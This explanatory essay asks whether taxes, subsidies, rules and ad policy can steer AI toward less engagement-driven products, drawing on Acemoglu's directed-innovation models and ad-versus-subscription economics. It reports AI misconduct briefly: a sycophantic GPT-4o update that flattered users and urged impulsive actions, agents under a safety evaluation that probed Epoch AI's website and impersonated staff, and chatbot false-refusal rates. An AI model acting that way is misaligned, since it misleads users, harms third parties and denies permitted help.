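# Can policy steer AI development toward safer, less engagement-driven products?

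## Engagement-driven AI products and the policy tools for changing them

An engagement-driven AI product is a chatbot or other AI system that its maker designs or trains to increase engagement, whether or not the extra use benefits the user. Engagement is use as measured by minutes spent, messages sent, return visits, or retention (the share of users who keep coming back). Social networks developed around these measures, and some chatbot companies now train their systems using them.

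Governments that want safer, less engagement-driven AI products can tax or ban a practice, fund research into alternatives, or promise to buy a better product if someone makes one. Economists call the kinds of technology that research effort goes into the "direction of innovation", as distinct from the total amount of innovation. Steering means deliberately using policy to change that direction. Governments have tried it for decades in energy and medicine but have barely begun in AI, so most of the evidence on whether it could work comes from other fields.

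### How engagement enters an AI product

Chai Research, which runs a platform of social chatbots, has published one of the plainest accounts of building an AI product for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to increase mean conversation length, which the company used to measure engagement. The company automatically labelled replies using signals from users' conversations, then trained a reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies, on those labels. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies and the system discarded those with low scores. The company ran an A/B test, giving different versions of the product to groups of 10,000 new daily users. Mean conversation length rose by up to 70 per cent and user retention by more than 30 per cent. Neither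 figure measures whether users benefited from the longer conversations.

By 2026 the same idea had become routine in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports results for fifteen versions of a character-based chatbot, including the lift in engagement "breadth" and "depth" (roughly, how many people use it and how much each of them uses it). The largest lift in depth was 19.4 per cent, but one version lost 2.9 per cent. Over the later versions, the rate of false refusals, where the chatbot declines a harmless request, fell from 48.8 to 20.4 per cent. This makes the engagement numbers harder to interpret, because people probably use a chatbot more when it refuses fewer harmless requests, and engagement metrics don't distinguish that gain from one produced by flattery.

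Users' ratings can also affect how a model behaves. After an update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained how these ratings enter training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on ideal answers from people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

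The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the new version of the GPT-4o model was noticeably sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Thumbs-up ratings measure approval rather than time spent, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI was trying to lengthen sessions. The episode is therefore evidence that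 training on user approval can go wrong even when a company isn't trying to increase time spent.

The rest is product design. Memory lets a chatbot carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next, which saves repetition but also makes it harder to switch to a rival. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. A persona gives the system a name and a steady character. Companion chatbots go further and are designed entirely around a continuing personal relationship with the user. Prompts to continue include a question at the end of a reply, an offer of a next task, or a notification the following morning. None of these features is bad in itself; for example, a good tutor also asks follow-up questions. Whether a product is engagement-driven depends on why its maker kept these features, and outsiders seldom learn the reason.

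Companies' own statements only partly establish whether their products are engagement-driven. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company measures success by whether people got done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The same post introduced a reminder that suggests a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, and return visits are ordinarily considered engagement. OpenAI's later usage report, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, presents more frequent use as adoption "deepening". That is a reasonable interpretation for a working tool, but "engagement-driven" is still a matter of degree, and if a regulator bans one metric, companies may substitute another.

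### Less engagement-driven and safer are separate goals

A safer product does less harm to its users and other people. Making a product less engaging can make it safer when the features that drive engagement are harmful, as trials of flattering chatbots suggest they sometimes are. But a product can meet one of these goals without meeting the other.

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can threaten harm that has nothing to do with anyone's attention. An agent working in the background has no conversation to prolong. In October 2026, during a safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated staff, according to an incident report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agents reached no private data, and they were under test, which is a milder case than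 a product on sale, but the harm they threatened was to a third party.

A chatbot can become safer without becoming less engagement-driven. In August 2025, OpenAI described work on tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress and point people to evidence-based help. If those tools work, ChatGPT will be safer for some of its most vulnerable users. But the tools don't require anyone to send fewer messages or come back less often, and OpenAI continued to track return visits.

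This difference affects which policy to choose. A tax on advertising in chatbots would not change the misbehaving agent, and a safety standard for distressed users could still let a company set a retention target for its companion chatbot.

### How consumer AI earns money

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, a subscription at $8 a month. The more expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gave five principles for the new business:

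- Advertising supports the company's mission by widening access to AI.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they stay separate and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them user data.
- Users control personalisation, and a way to avoid ads will always exist, including a paid tier.
- OpenAI does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts user trust ahead of revenue.

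The tests began in February, and the advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by 31 August advertising had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users, and ads ran in over 40 countries. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put the weekly audience at 1.2 billion.

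OpenAI's $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue is about a fortieth of its total, which SiliconANGLE reported was on course to exceed $40 billion. Advertising brings in roughly a dollar a year per weekly user, compared with $96 for a year's subscription to ChatGPT Go. But OpenAI told investors in April to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate*. OpenAI's advertising incentive to want more conversations is modest today but would become strong if revenue grew that much.

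How advertisers pay also matters. OpenAI noted in August that most campaigns now use prices per click or bids for an outcome such as a sale. A click earns the same after two minutes of chat as after an hour, so revenue does not depend directly on session length, although more conversations create more places for an ad. Free users can also decline ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

Critics doubt that the principles will hold, and their best argument is that users cannot verify them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) argues that users cannot tell from an ad label whether training has tilted the answer above it, because they have no access to training data or fine-tuning methods. The centre asks for independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who work on the model's alignment (making it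 serve human interests). It also predicted that advertisers would want more than a labelled box. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let a person who clicks an ad start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. ChatGPT's own answer can remain independent under this arrangement, but the ad is now a chatbot whose sponsor has an incentive to keep the person talking until they buy.

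Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead sells subscriptions and business access. It has publicly committed to keep Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI's decision to run them. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra message adds to the company's computing costs but brings in no revenue, which removes one reason to prolong conversations. The company still needs customers to renew, however, and they can renew out of habit or attachment as well as because the product does good work. Extra use does bring in revenue from business customers who pay by usage, but someone at the customer's firm sees the bill.

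### The policy tools

Push policies pay for research inputs before anyone knows the results, while pull policies pay only for results. Other tools are constraints that make a practice more expensive or unlawful.

| Tool | What it does | Kind | Possible use on AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Raises the cost of an activity | Constraint | A levy on advertising revenue from chatbots |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost of an activity | Push if it pays for research, pull if it pays for sales | A tax credit for research on detecting sycophancy |
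| Rule | Requires or forbids a practice | Constraint | A ban on session length as a training signal |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm it causes | Constraint | Damages for a user whom a chatbot led into danger |
| Grant | Funds researchers in advance | Push | Money for a university to build a tutoring model |
| Prize | Rewards a team that meets a stated goal | Pull | An award for measured learning gains per hour of use |
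| Advance market commitment | Binds a buyer, before a product exists or reaches scale, to buy or subsidise it if it meets set conditions | Pull | A guaranteed price for a mental-health chatbot that passes a clinical trial |
| Public purchasing | Uses government's own buying to favour certain products | Pull | School contracts that exclude engagement targets |

Some US states already have rules for companion chatbots. The other tools for reducing engagement are still mostly proposals. Pull tools, such as prizes, require someone to define success. Minutes of use are easy to count, but a prize for reducing them could go to a product so poor that people stop using it. A grant doesn't require that definition, but the funder pays whether or not the work produces anything useful.

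### What would count as evidence of steering

If chatbots look less engagement-driven after a government adopts one of these tools, that alone is weak evidence that the policy caused the change. ChatGPT, for example, has had break reminders since August 2025. If a law requiring them had taken effect a year later, anyone counting products with reminders could have credited the law with a feature ChatGPT already had. A study needs a comparison group of companies, countries or product lines that the policy didn't affect and that would plausibly have developed in the same way as the affected ones without the policy.

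An evaluation of safety funding also has to separate new work from relabelled work. Money for "safe AI" gives companies a reason to describe existing work as safety research, such as reliability testing they would have done anyway. Counting papers or patents by topic does little to detect this. Tracking budgets and staff time works better, especially if the records also show where staff came from, because a laboratory that staffs a new project with people from another safety team has not increased its total safety effort.

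Evidence on the final stage, the product, should cover what companies shipped, with which defaults, and how many people used it, because a method that stays in a journal or in a setting nobody switches on doesn't affect users. Energy and drug research have long records of patents and trials, so in those fields the early stages are easier to observe than the final one.

Companies' own A/B tests have excellent comparison groups, but they measure the effects of product changes rather than of policies. Chai's test measured how a reward model affected conversations, so it could not show what would lead Chai to choose a different one. The argument for steering requires evidence that policy changes what companies build and that what they build affects how people fare, and a single study rarely covers both.

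### How fast the target moves

Any policy also has to keep up with the technology, which is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025, and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. At the average rate, an ability that costs a dollar when a legislature starts drafting a bill costs under a cent two years later. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell much more slowly, by about half each year. Zhu also found that the price per completed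 task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use more tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for. The estimates are compatible because existing abilities can become much cheaper while people spend the savings on harder work. The falling price of existing abilities may matter more for policy, since a persuasive AI companion does not need the newest model. A rule written for a few large developers could take effect after many small ones have learned to build the same product.

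## The economic theory of the direction of innovation

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when something firms need, such as labour, becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The modern theory that grew from this idea, directed technical change, is mainly the work of Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who set it out in papers published in 1998 and 2002. In his account, profit incentives determine which of several competing technologies researchers improve, so a government can redirect research by changing how profitable each technology is.

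Acemoglu set out to explain why the pay of college-educated workers in the United States rose steeply relative to everyone else's in the 1980s. Their number had grown quickly, which should have lowered their relative pay. He argued that more graduates made a larger market for the tools graduates use, so firms developed more of those tools, which raised the demand for graduates. *14.452 Economic Growth* (Acemoglu 2024) gives an opposite case from the nineteenth century, when unskilled workers were becoming plentiful and manufacturers developed interchangeable parts, which replaced skilled craftsmen.

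### How profits direct research

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) extends the model to examine whether markets steer innovation in the right direction. A fixed number of scientists can work on either of two technologies with similar uses. A scientist earns the profit from selling any new machine she invents, so she works on whichever technology pays more per unit of effort. Scientists switch technologies until both pay the same or everyone is working on one.

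The model assumes a fixed number of scientists, so anyone who joins one technology has to leave the other. Policy can therefore change the direction of innovation in the model but not its total. A fixed number of scientists is a strong assumption for AI, where a company can raise money and hire for both technologies.

The profit from an invention depends on the markup (the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit) and on two other effects. The market-size effect is that an invention earns more when more people will use it. The price effect is that an invention earns more when the good it helps to make is expensive, which usually means scarce. These effects can oppose each other, because improving a technology increases output, which lowers the price of that output.

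Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily the economy swaps one technology for the other when their relative cost changes. Strictly, σ describes substitution between the workers who specialise in each technology, but it rises as the products become easier to substitute for each other. When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger and research goes to the bigger market, whereas below 1 the price effect is stronger and research goes to whatever has become scarce.

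Agricultural research showed the price effect after the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion that ruined much of the American Midwest in the 1930s. Research shifted toward the crops that had suffered most. Acemoglu takes this as evidence that σ was below 1, because otherwise researchers would have abandoned the damaged crops for healthier ones. Two chatbots that can answer the same question are probably much easier to substitute for each other than two crops are, so a σ above 1 is the natural starting assumption for AI products.

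### Path dependence and lock-in

Past research also affects the pay-off from new research. Path dependence, written δ (delta), is the tendency of past advances in one technology to make further advances in the same technology easier. In the model, the rate of new inventions in technology 1 is

η₁ × N₁^((1+δ)/2) × N₂^((1−δ)/2) × S₁

where N₁ and N₂ are the stocks of past inventions in the two technologies, S₁ is the number of scientists working on technology 1, and η₁ is a constant for how productive they are. If δ is 0, past work in both fields helps equally. If δ is 1, only a field's own past work helps.

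Suppose technology 2 doubles its lead over technology 1. Its output becomes more plentiful and cheaper, which multiplies the relative profit from each new invention by 2^(−1/σ). Its scientists also have more to build on, which multiplies their relative productivity by 2^δ. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.2, these factors are 0.71 and 1.15, and their product is 0.81. Working on technology 2 then pays 19 per cent less than before relative to technology 1, so scientists move back to technology 1 and the lead shrinks.

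With σ = 6 and the same δ, the factors are 0.89 and 1.15, and their product is 1.02. The lead has made technology 2 slightly more attractive, so more scientists join it and the lead grows again. When δ is greater than 1/σ, research ends up entirely in one technology, and a head start can decide which one, even if the other would have been better for society. When δ is less than 1/σ, research returns to the same long-run balance wherever it starts.

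### How far the market can be from the best mix

Scientists and firms ignore externalities, which are costs or benefits of their activity that fall on others and are not reflected in prices. They also favor research on inventions that can be sold at a high markup, because the inventor keeps more of the value, even though the high price means that fewer people use the invention.

Acemoglu compares the market's mix of technologies with the mix that a planner would choose. His planner can move scientists but cannot tax pollution or force prices down, which isolates the loss from misdirected research. The comparison comes down to one formula, which holds when δσ is below 1:

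**best ratio ÷ market ratio = [ (μ₁/μ₂) × (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁) ]^( σ/(1−δσ) )**

- The "ratio" is N₂/N₁, the amount of technology 2 relative to technology 1. An answer of 1 means that the market has the mix right. An answer of 0.5 means that the best mix has half as much technology 2, relative to technology 1, as the market produces.
- μ₁ and μ₂ are the markups on the two technologies.
- τ₁ and τ₂ are the externalities. A value of 0.1 means that harm to others cancels a tenth of the extra output an advance brings. A benefit to others has a negative value.
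- σ is the elasticity of substitution, and δ is path dependence.

Because of the exponent, small harms cause large distortions. When the two technologies are close substitutes, or when past work matters a lot, a small difference in profit draws many scientists to the more profitable technology.

In Acemoglu's energy case, technology 1 is clean and technology 2 burns fossil fuel. He assumes equal markups, so the first two terms cancel out. He sets τ₁ at 0 and τ₂ at 0.13, and gets σ = 2.73 and δ = 0.19 from patents in the car industry. The bracket is therefore 1 − 0.13 = 0.87, and the exponent is σ/(1 − δσ) = 2.73/0.48, or about 5.7. Raising 0.87 to that power gives about 0.45 (he reports 0.44, from unrounded inputs). So when the harm from fossil-fuel technology is worth 13 per cent of its benefit, the best ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology is less than half the ratio the market delivers.

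| Field | Technology 2, which the market favours too much | Source of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Estimated welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines that replace workers | τ₂ = 0.07, from lost earnings | 0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
| Health care | Treatment after illness, as against prevention | Markups of 1.70 against 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
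| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology | τ₂ = 0.13, from US climate damage | 0.44 | About 3% of consumption |

Acemoglu calls these results suggestive, and they vary considerably with the inputs. For automation, he counts the pay that workers typically lose after losing a job, about 15 per cent, as a cost that employers ignore. If only half the workforce stands to lose that much, the ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.91. Restricting the sample to the rich countries of the OECD lowers the ratio to 0.34 in one version. For health care, he lacked detailed data separating preventive from curative research, so he took σ and δ from how medical research responds to the burden of different diseases.

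The energy result depends on whose harm counts. The τ₂ of 0.13 covers damage to the United States only. Counting damage to the whole world raises τ₂ to 0.94, and the best mix then has almost no fossil-fuel technology. The calculation shows how much research is misdirected, given a harm that someone has already measured. It cannot test whether a technology is harmful, because with equal markups any positive τ₂ will put the answer below 1.

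### What the formula would give for engagement-driven AI

Acemoglu estimated σ and δ for automation, health care and energy, but not for AI products. The numbers below are invented to show what a government would need to find out.

Let technology 1 be chatbots designed to finish the user's task, and technology 2 be engagement-driven chatbots. Assume equal markups, no externality from technology 1, τ₂ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. If σ is 2, the exponent is 2/0.6, or 3.3, and the answer is 0.70, which means the best mix has 30 per cent less engagement-driven technology relative to the alternative. If σ is 4, with the same assumed harm, the exponent is 4/0.2, or 20, and the answer is 0.12, which means 88 per cent less. At σ = 5, δσ reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies. Even a regulator who knew the harm exactly couldn't tell from that alone whether the market needed a small correction or a large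 one.

It isn't obvious which value of σ is more realistic. If chatbots had the same cost shares as energy, a σ of 4 would mean that a 1 per cent change in the products' relative price shifted their relative sales by about 12 per cent. Few markets are that sensitive to price. But most people pay nothing for a chatbot, so the relevant measure is how readily they switch when one becomes a little better or more pleasant. Stored memories and habits make them less likely to switch.

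There are arguments both ways on δ too. A company can adapt one underlying model into either kind of product, so general advances help both, which suggests a low δ. User data suggests a higher one, because a company that trains on its users' conversations, as Chai did, gets more material for the next round of engagement training with every new user.

Markups could matter more than harm. If engagement-driven chatbots caused no harm but had a markup of 100 per cent, against 50 per cent for the alternative, the result with σ = 2 and δ = 0.2 would be 0.26, a much bigger distortion than a harm of 10 per cent produces. Companies' financial accounts may therefore be as useful to a regulator as studies of users' mental health.

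### Why a tax and a research subsidy can beat a tax alone

The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) found that when policy also affects the direction of research, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. In the paper's model, the economy produces goods from clean and dirty inputs, and the dirty technology starts well ahead. Without intervention, scientists keep improving the dirty technology because it has the larger market and the more advanced machines.

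The market fails in two ways here. Producers ignore the pollution they cause now, which a tax on dirty inputs corrects. Scientists also ignore how much a clean invention helps later clean inventors, because they earn nothing from that help. A tax can correct this second failure by making dirty research less profitable, but it must then be higher than the pollution alone would justify, and people give up more consumption today than they need to. A research subsidy encourages clean research directly, so the tax can stay lower.

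An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2011), quantifies the difference. In one case, where clean and dirty inputs were very close substitutes, a government using only a tax had to set the initial tax 20 times higher than a government using both tools. Across the four cases they tried, relying on the tax alone was equivalent to losing between 0.95 and 2.7 per cent of consumption.

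The subsidy can stop once clean technology is far enough ahead that scientists would choose it without help. Whether the tax can stop as well depends on how easily clean inputs replace dirty ones:

- If the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is above 1.5 (with the paper's cost shares), dirty production eventually dies away and the tax can end too.
- Between 1 and 1.5, research stays clean after the subsidy ends, but a growing economy keeps buying more of the dirty input, so some intervention has to be permanent.
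- Below 1, where each input needs the other, a temporary subsidy has no effect on the long-run split of research.

Each year of delay widens the dirty technology's lead, so the subsidy has to last longer and the economy grows slowly for longer while the clean technology catches up.

A temporary subsidy can redirect research permanently only if there is lock-in. In the 2012 model, each technology builds only on its own past, which is equivalent to δ = 1. The leading technology keeps its scientists, so a large enough temporary subsidy can permanently reverse the lead. In Acemoglu's 2023 main results, δσ is at most 0.53 in each of the three fields. At those values, research drifts back to the market balance once the subsidy ends, so a government that wants a lasting change has to keep subsidizing or taxing.

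The same would hold for chatbots. If engagement research builds mainly on earlier engagement research, a large one-off programme for alternatives might be enough for a lasting shift. It seems more likely that both kinds of product draw on the same underlying models. In that case, a five-year grant programme would probably produce about five years of different research and whatever products came out of it, and a permanent rule or tax would matter more.

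### Steering or redistribution

A government worried about a technology's effects on people can steer its development or leave it alone and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, compare the two approaches for AI and work. Their criteria for whether an innovation is good for workers include whether it complements labour and how well paid the affected workers are. In their model, steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient, because a country that can move money efficiently from winners to losers has less reason to interfere with what inventors do. The underlying premise, stated in their earlier slides (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2022), is that well-paid jobs are worth protecting either because large-scale redistribution is impossible or because paid work gives people something that money does not.

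As AI improves and begins to devalue labour, steering it to protect jobs at first becomes more valuable. Past a critical threshold, the gains from steering decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution, presumably because labour is then worth too little to justify protecting jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz add that any remaining steering should focus less on making workers productive and more on human well-being.

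That last point is relevant to engagement-driven products. Their case for redistribution assumes that people lose income, which a transfer can replace. A cash payment is a poor remedy for someone whom a chatbot has drawn away from friends or encouraged in a delusion. So if these harms are real, the case for steering AI away from engagement should hold even in a country with an excellent welfare state.

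### Can governments know which technology is better?

Critics of steering argue that nobody knows enough to do it. In the 2023 Noahpinion post *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks whether someone in 1870, given a list of coming inventions that included electricity, cars and mass production, could have told which would raise wages and which would destroy jobs. Cars put people who looked after horses out of work, but they also created factory jobs that nobody could have counted in advance. Smith doubts that an economist could sort the inventions even with hindsight.

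Experts aren't much better at predicting how AI will affect jobs. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Smith expects that a government panel would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. He would focus instead on unions and cash benefits, which help however the technology develops.

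*AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, makes a similar case against steering, using the example of "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. Self-checkout tills are the usual example. To identify one in advance, an official would have to predict how workers will use it, whether firms will become more efficient, and what later inventions it will lead to. The mechanical telephone switch displaced many women who worked as operators, and those who found new jobs often earned less, but it also led to modern telecommunications. EIG adds that a few large AI companies know far more than their regulators and could end up writing the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

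The goal of steering innovation can itself be unclear. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose nine policy directions to encourage AI that helps workers. The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for technology that raises welfare and makes incomes more equal, but in *WTF is pro-worker AI* he writes that he does not know what "pro-worker AI" means and doubts that their paper defines it.

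Acemoglu accepts much of this. He thinks the market is the best place to experiment, and that governments have often failed when they tried to pick winners. But he argues that governments can correct a measured harm without picking winners. A carbon tax makes every polluting technology more expensive, and the official who sets it needs to know the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, not whether solar panels or nuclear reactors will turn out better. For this reason, he limits his calculations to externalities and markups, and leaves out distortions that are harder to quantify, such as research fads.

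The reply is strong on carbon but weaker on jobs. His automation estimate uses the effect of past industrial robots on employment, but Smith argues that old technologies are a poor guide to new ones. The reply also supports taxes better than subsidies. A government can wait to tax a harm until it appears, but it has to decide which projects count as clean before it funds research. The 2012 result depends on both tools, so it requires more of a government than he admits.

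One advantage of targeting engagement rather than jobs is that researchers can use an A/B test to measure within a few weeks whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier, without having to forecast the labour market of 2070. Smith's 1870 test is therefore much less damaging to a policy that targets engagement.

Harm from chatbots is harder to price than harm from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a tax can be based directly on an estimate of that damage, such as the $185 a tonne worldwide that Acemoglu used. A minute of chatbot use has no constant value, because it might provide a useful lesson or flattery that encourages a bad decision. Companies can also miss the harm, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update in 2025.

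Much of the harm also falls on the users themselves, who chose the product. Harm that people foresee and accept is not an externality, so the case for a tax depends on harm to others or harm to themselves that users misjudge, as children may. These harms are hard to separate from ordinary enjoyment, and errors in estimating them can change the result a lot. In the hypothetical case with σ = 4, halving the assumed harm from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the answer from 0.12 to 0.36. If a product does more good than harm to others, a tax pushes research in the wrong direction.

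According to Ditta's summary of his talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, Acemoglu would use corrective taxes where economists can estimate the social cost reasonably well. Other harms may need strict rules instead, and his example is the effect of social media on children's mental health, if the evidence continues to show that it is serious. Such a rule needs good evidence that a particular practice hurts people, but it doesn't need a price on each minute of use. His reply to the critics can therefore support banning a practice that trials have shown to be harmful, but not yet a general tax on engagement, because neither his estimates nor his talk supplies the figure needed to set the rate.

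## Models of how advertising and subscriptions shape AI products

Advertising is easier to tax than engagement because companies already record their advertising revenue. Whether an advertising tax would improve AI products depends on how a product's source of income affects its design. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of this, which differ on who gains from advertising. In one of them, a company makes its users worse off without showing any ads.

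### What session length hides

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a considered self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The considered self decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self loses interest. The model was built for social media feeds, but an "item" could also be a chatbot's reply.

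Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item while the considered self still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self into the next one.

They give two formulas:

**expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)**

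**expected net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)**

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses W with every item.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The session lasts 5 items and the net benefit is 5. A company can double the session to 10 items in two ways. If it makes the product interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.9, the net benefit doubles to 10. If it makes the product more tempting, so that p rises to 5/6, the net benefit falls to zero. The session lasts 10 items in both cases, so the company can't tell from session length which kind of product it has built. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app, and engagement, which had been rising with p, drops to zero.

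More tempting products aren't always worse. If the change that raises p to 0.5 also raises v to 2.4, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6. A ban on every feature that lengthens sessions would therefore remove some that users are glad to have.

A company that sold only subscriptions and no advertising would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot on session length. The model treats each item as independent of the last, whereas a chatbot adapts its replies to what users have just written, which probably gives it more ways to tempt them.

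### Why advertising can hurt people who never see it

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies a different harm, in which ads lead people to buy things that don't suit them. In the basic model, a platform offers entertainment and earns money from either ads or a subscription fee. One firm advertises a product that suits some users and not others. The ad gives each user a good or bad impression of the product, and some users get a good impression even though the product is wrong for them. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it.

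In the paper's numerical illustration, the product suits half of the users. The ad gives a good impression to 70 per cent of the people it suits and 30 per cent of the people it doesn't. Sophisticated users put the chance that the product suits them at 70 per cent after a good impression and 30 per cent after a bad one. These beliefs average 50 per cent, the same as before the ad. Naive users think that an unsuitable product never makes a good impression. They are therefore certain that the product suits them after a good impression, and put the chance at 23 per cent after a bad one, so their average belief rises to about 62 per cent. The ad raises total demand only among naive users, so the firm pays to reach only them.

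If misleading impressions are common enough, the platform chooses advertising. It shows naive users as many ads as they will tolerate, and they tolerate a lot because they think the ads are useful. These users buy too much, and the extra demand leads the firm to raise its price. Sophisticated users then pay the higher price too, even if they have never seen an ad. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

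Subscriptions avoid this loss but don't make users better off. The platform is a monopolist, so it sets the fee equal to the full value users get from the content.

More competition doesn't solve the problem. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until price equalled cost, but when ads give users different impressions of the products, each firm can charge more to the customers who prefer its own. Competition between two platforms drives subscription fees down to zero, so they can profit only from advertising. A platform can't win over naive users by showing fewer ads, because those users overvalue ads. Competition does lower the number of ads somewhat, but when platforms can also choose how misleading their ads are, each chooses the most misleading kind available.

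A flat tax on advertising revenue makes subscriptions relatively more profitable, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a high enough rate improves welfare, though they do not calculate that rate. A low rate might achieve little, because a platform that keeps 90 per cent of its advertising revenue still has reason to maximize it. The ideal amount of advertising is above zero, since ads also inform people. A more precise policy in the model taxes only the advertising above a set level and adds subsidies for the product and for free access.

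The model fits chatbots only partly. In the model, users spend a fixed amount of time on the platform, so it can't show whether advertising makes a product more engaging. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider it less suitable for search, where people mainly want an answer and have no choice of plans. Chatbot users often want an answer too, but they can usually choose a plan.

### When advertising pays for the service

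*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models an AI platform that offers a menu of plans, each with a price, an amount of advertising and a level of quality. In the model, higher quality, such as a better model or more messages, costs more to provide. But a better service also earns more from each ad, because a more capable AI can match ads to users more accurately. Ads make the service less useful, for example by slanting a recommendation or making users reluctant to share private details.

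The platform is a monopolist and can't tell how much each user values quality. With subscriptions alone, it gives no useful service to the half of users who value quality least. It could serve them cheaply, but a decent cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to downgrade. Advertising revenue can make the cheap plan worth offering anyway.

In one of the paper's examples, a full load of ads reduces the service's usefulness by 60 per cent. The model then divides users as follows.

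| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | What they get | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ads and no useful service | No change |
| 25% to 67% | Useful service with full ads | Better off |
| 67% to 85% | Better service with some ads | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The best service, without ads | Worse off |

The top group gets the same service as under subscriptions alone but pays more. The plans below are worse, so these customers have less reason to downgrade and the platform can raise their price. Consumers as a whole are about 17 per cent worse off than under subscriptions alone. Total welfare, which includes the platform's profit, is still higher with advertising.

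A ban on advertising would reverse these changes. Users between 25 and 50 per cent in the ranking would lose their useful service, those between 50 and 67 per cent would get a worse one, and the top third would gain. The ban would therefore harm the people least willing to pay for AI.

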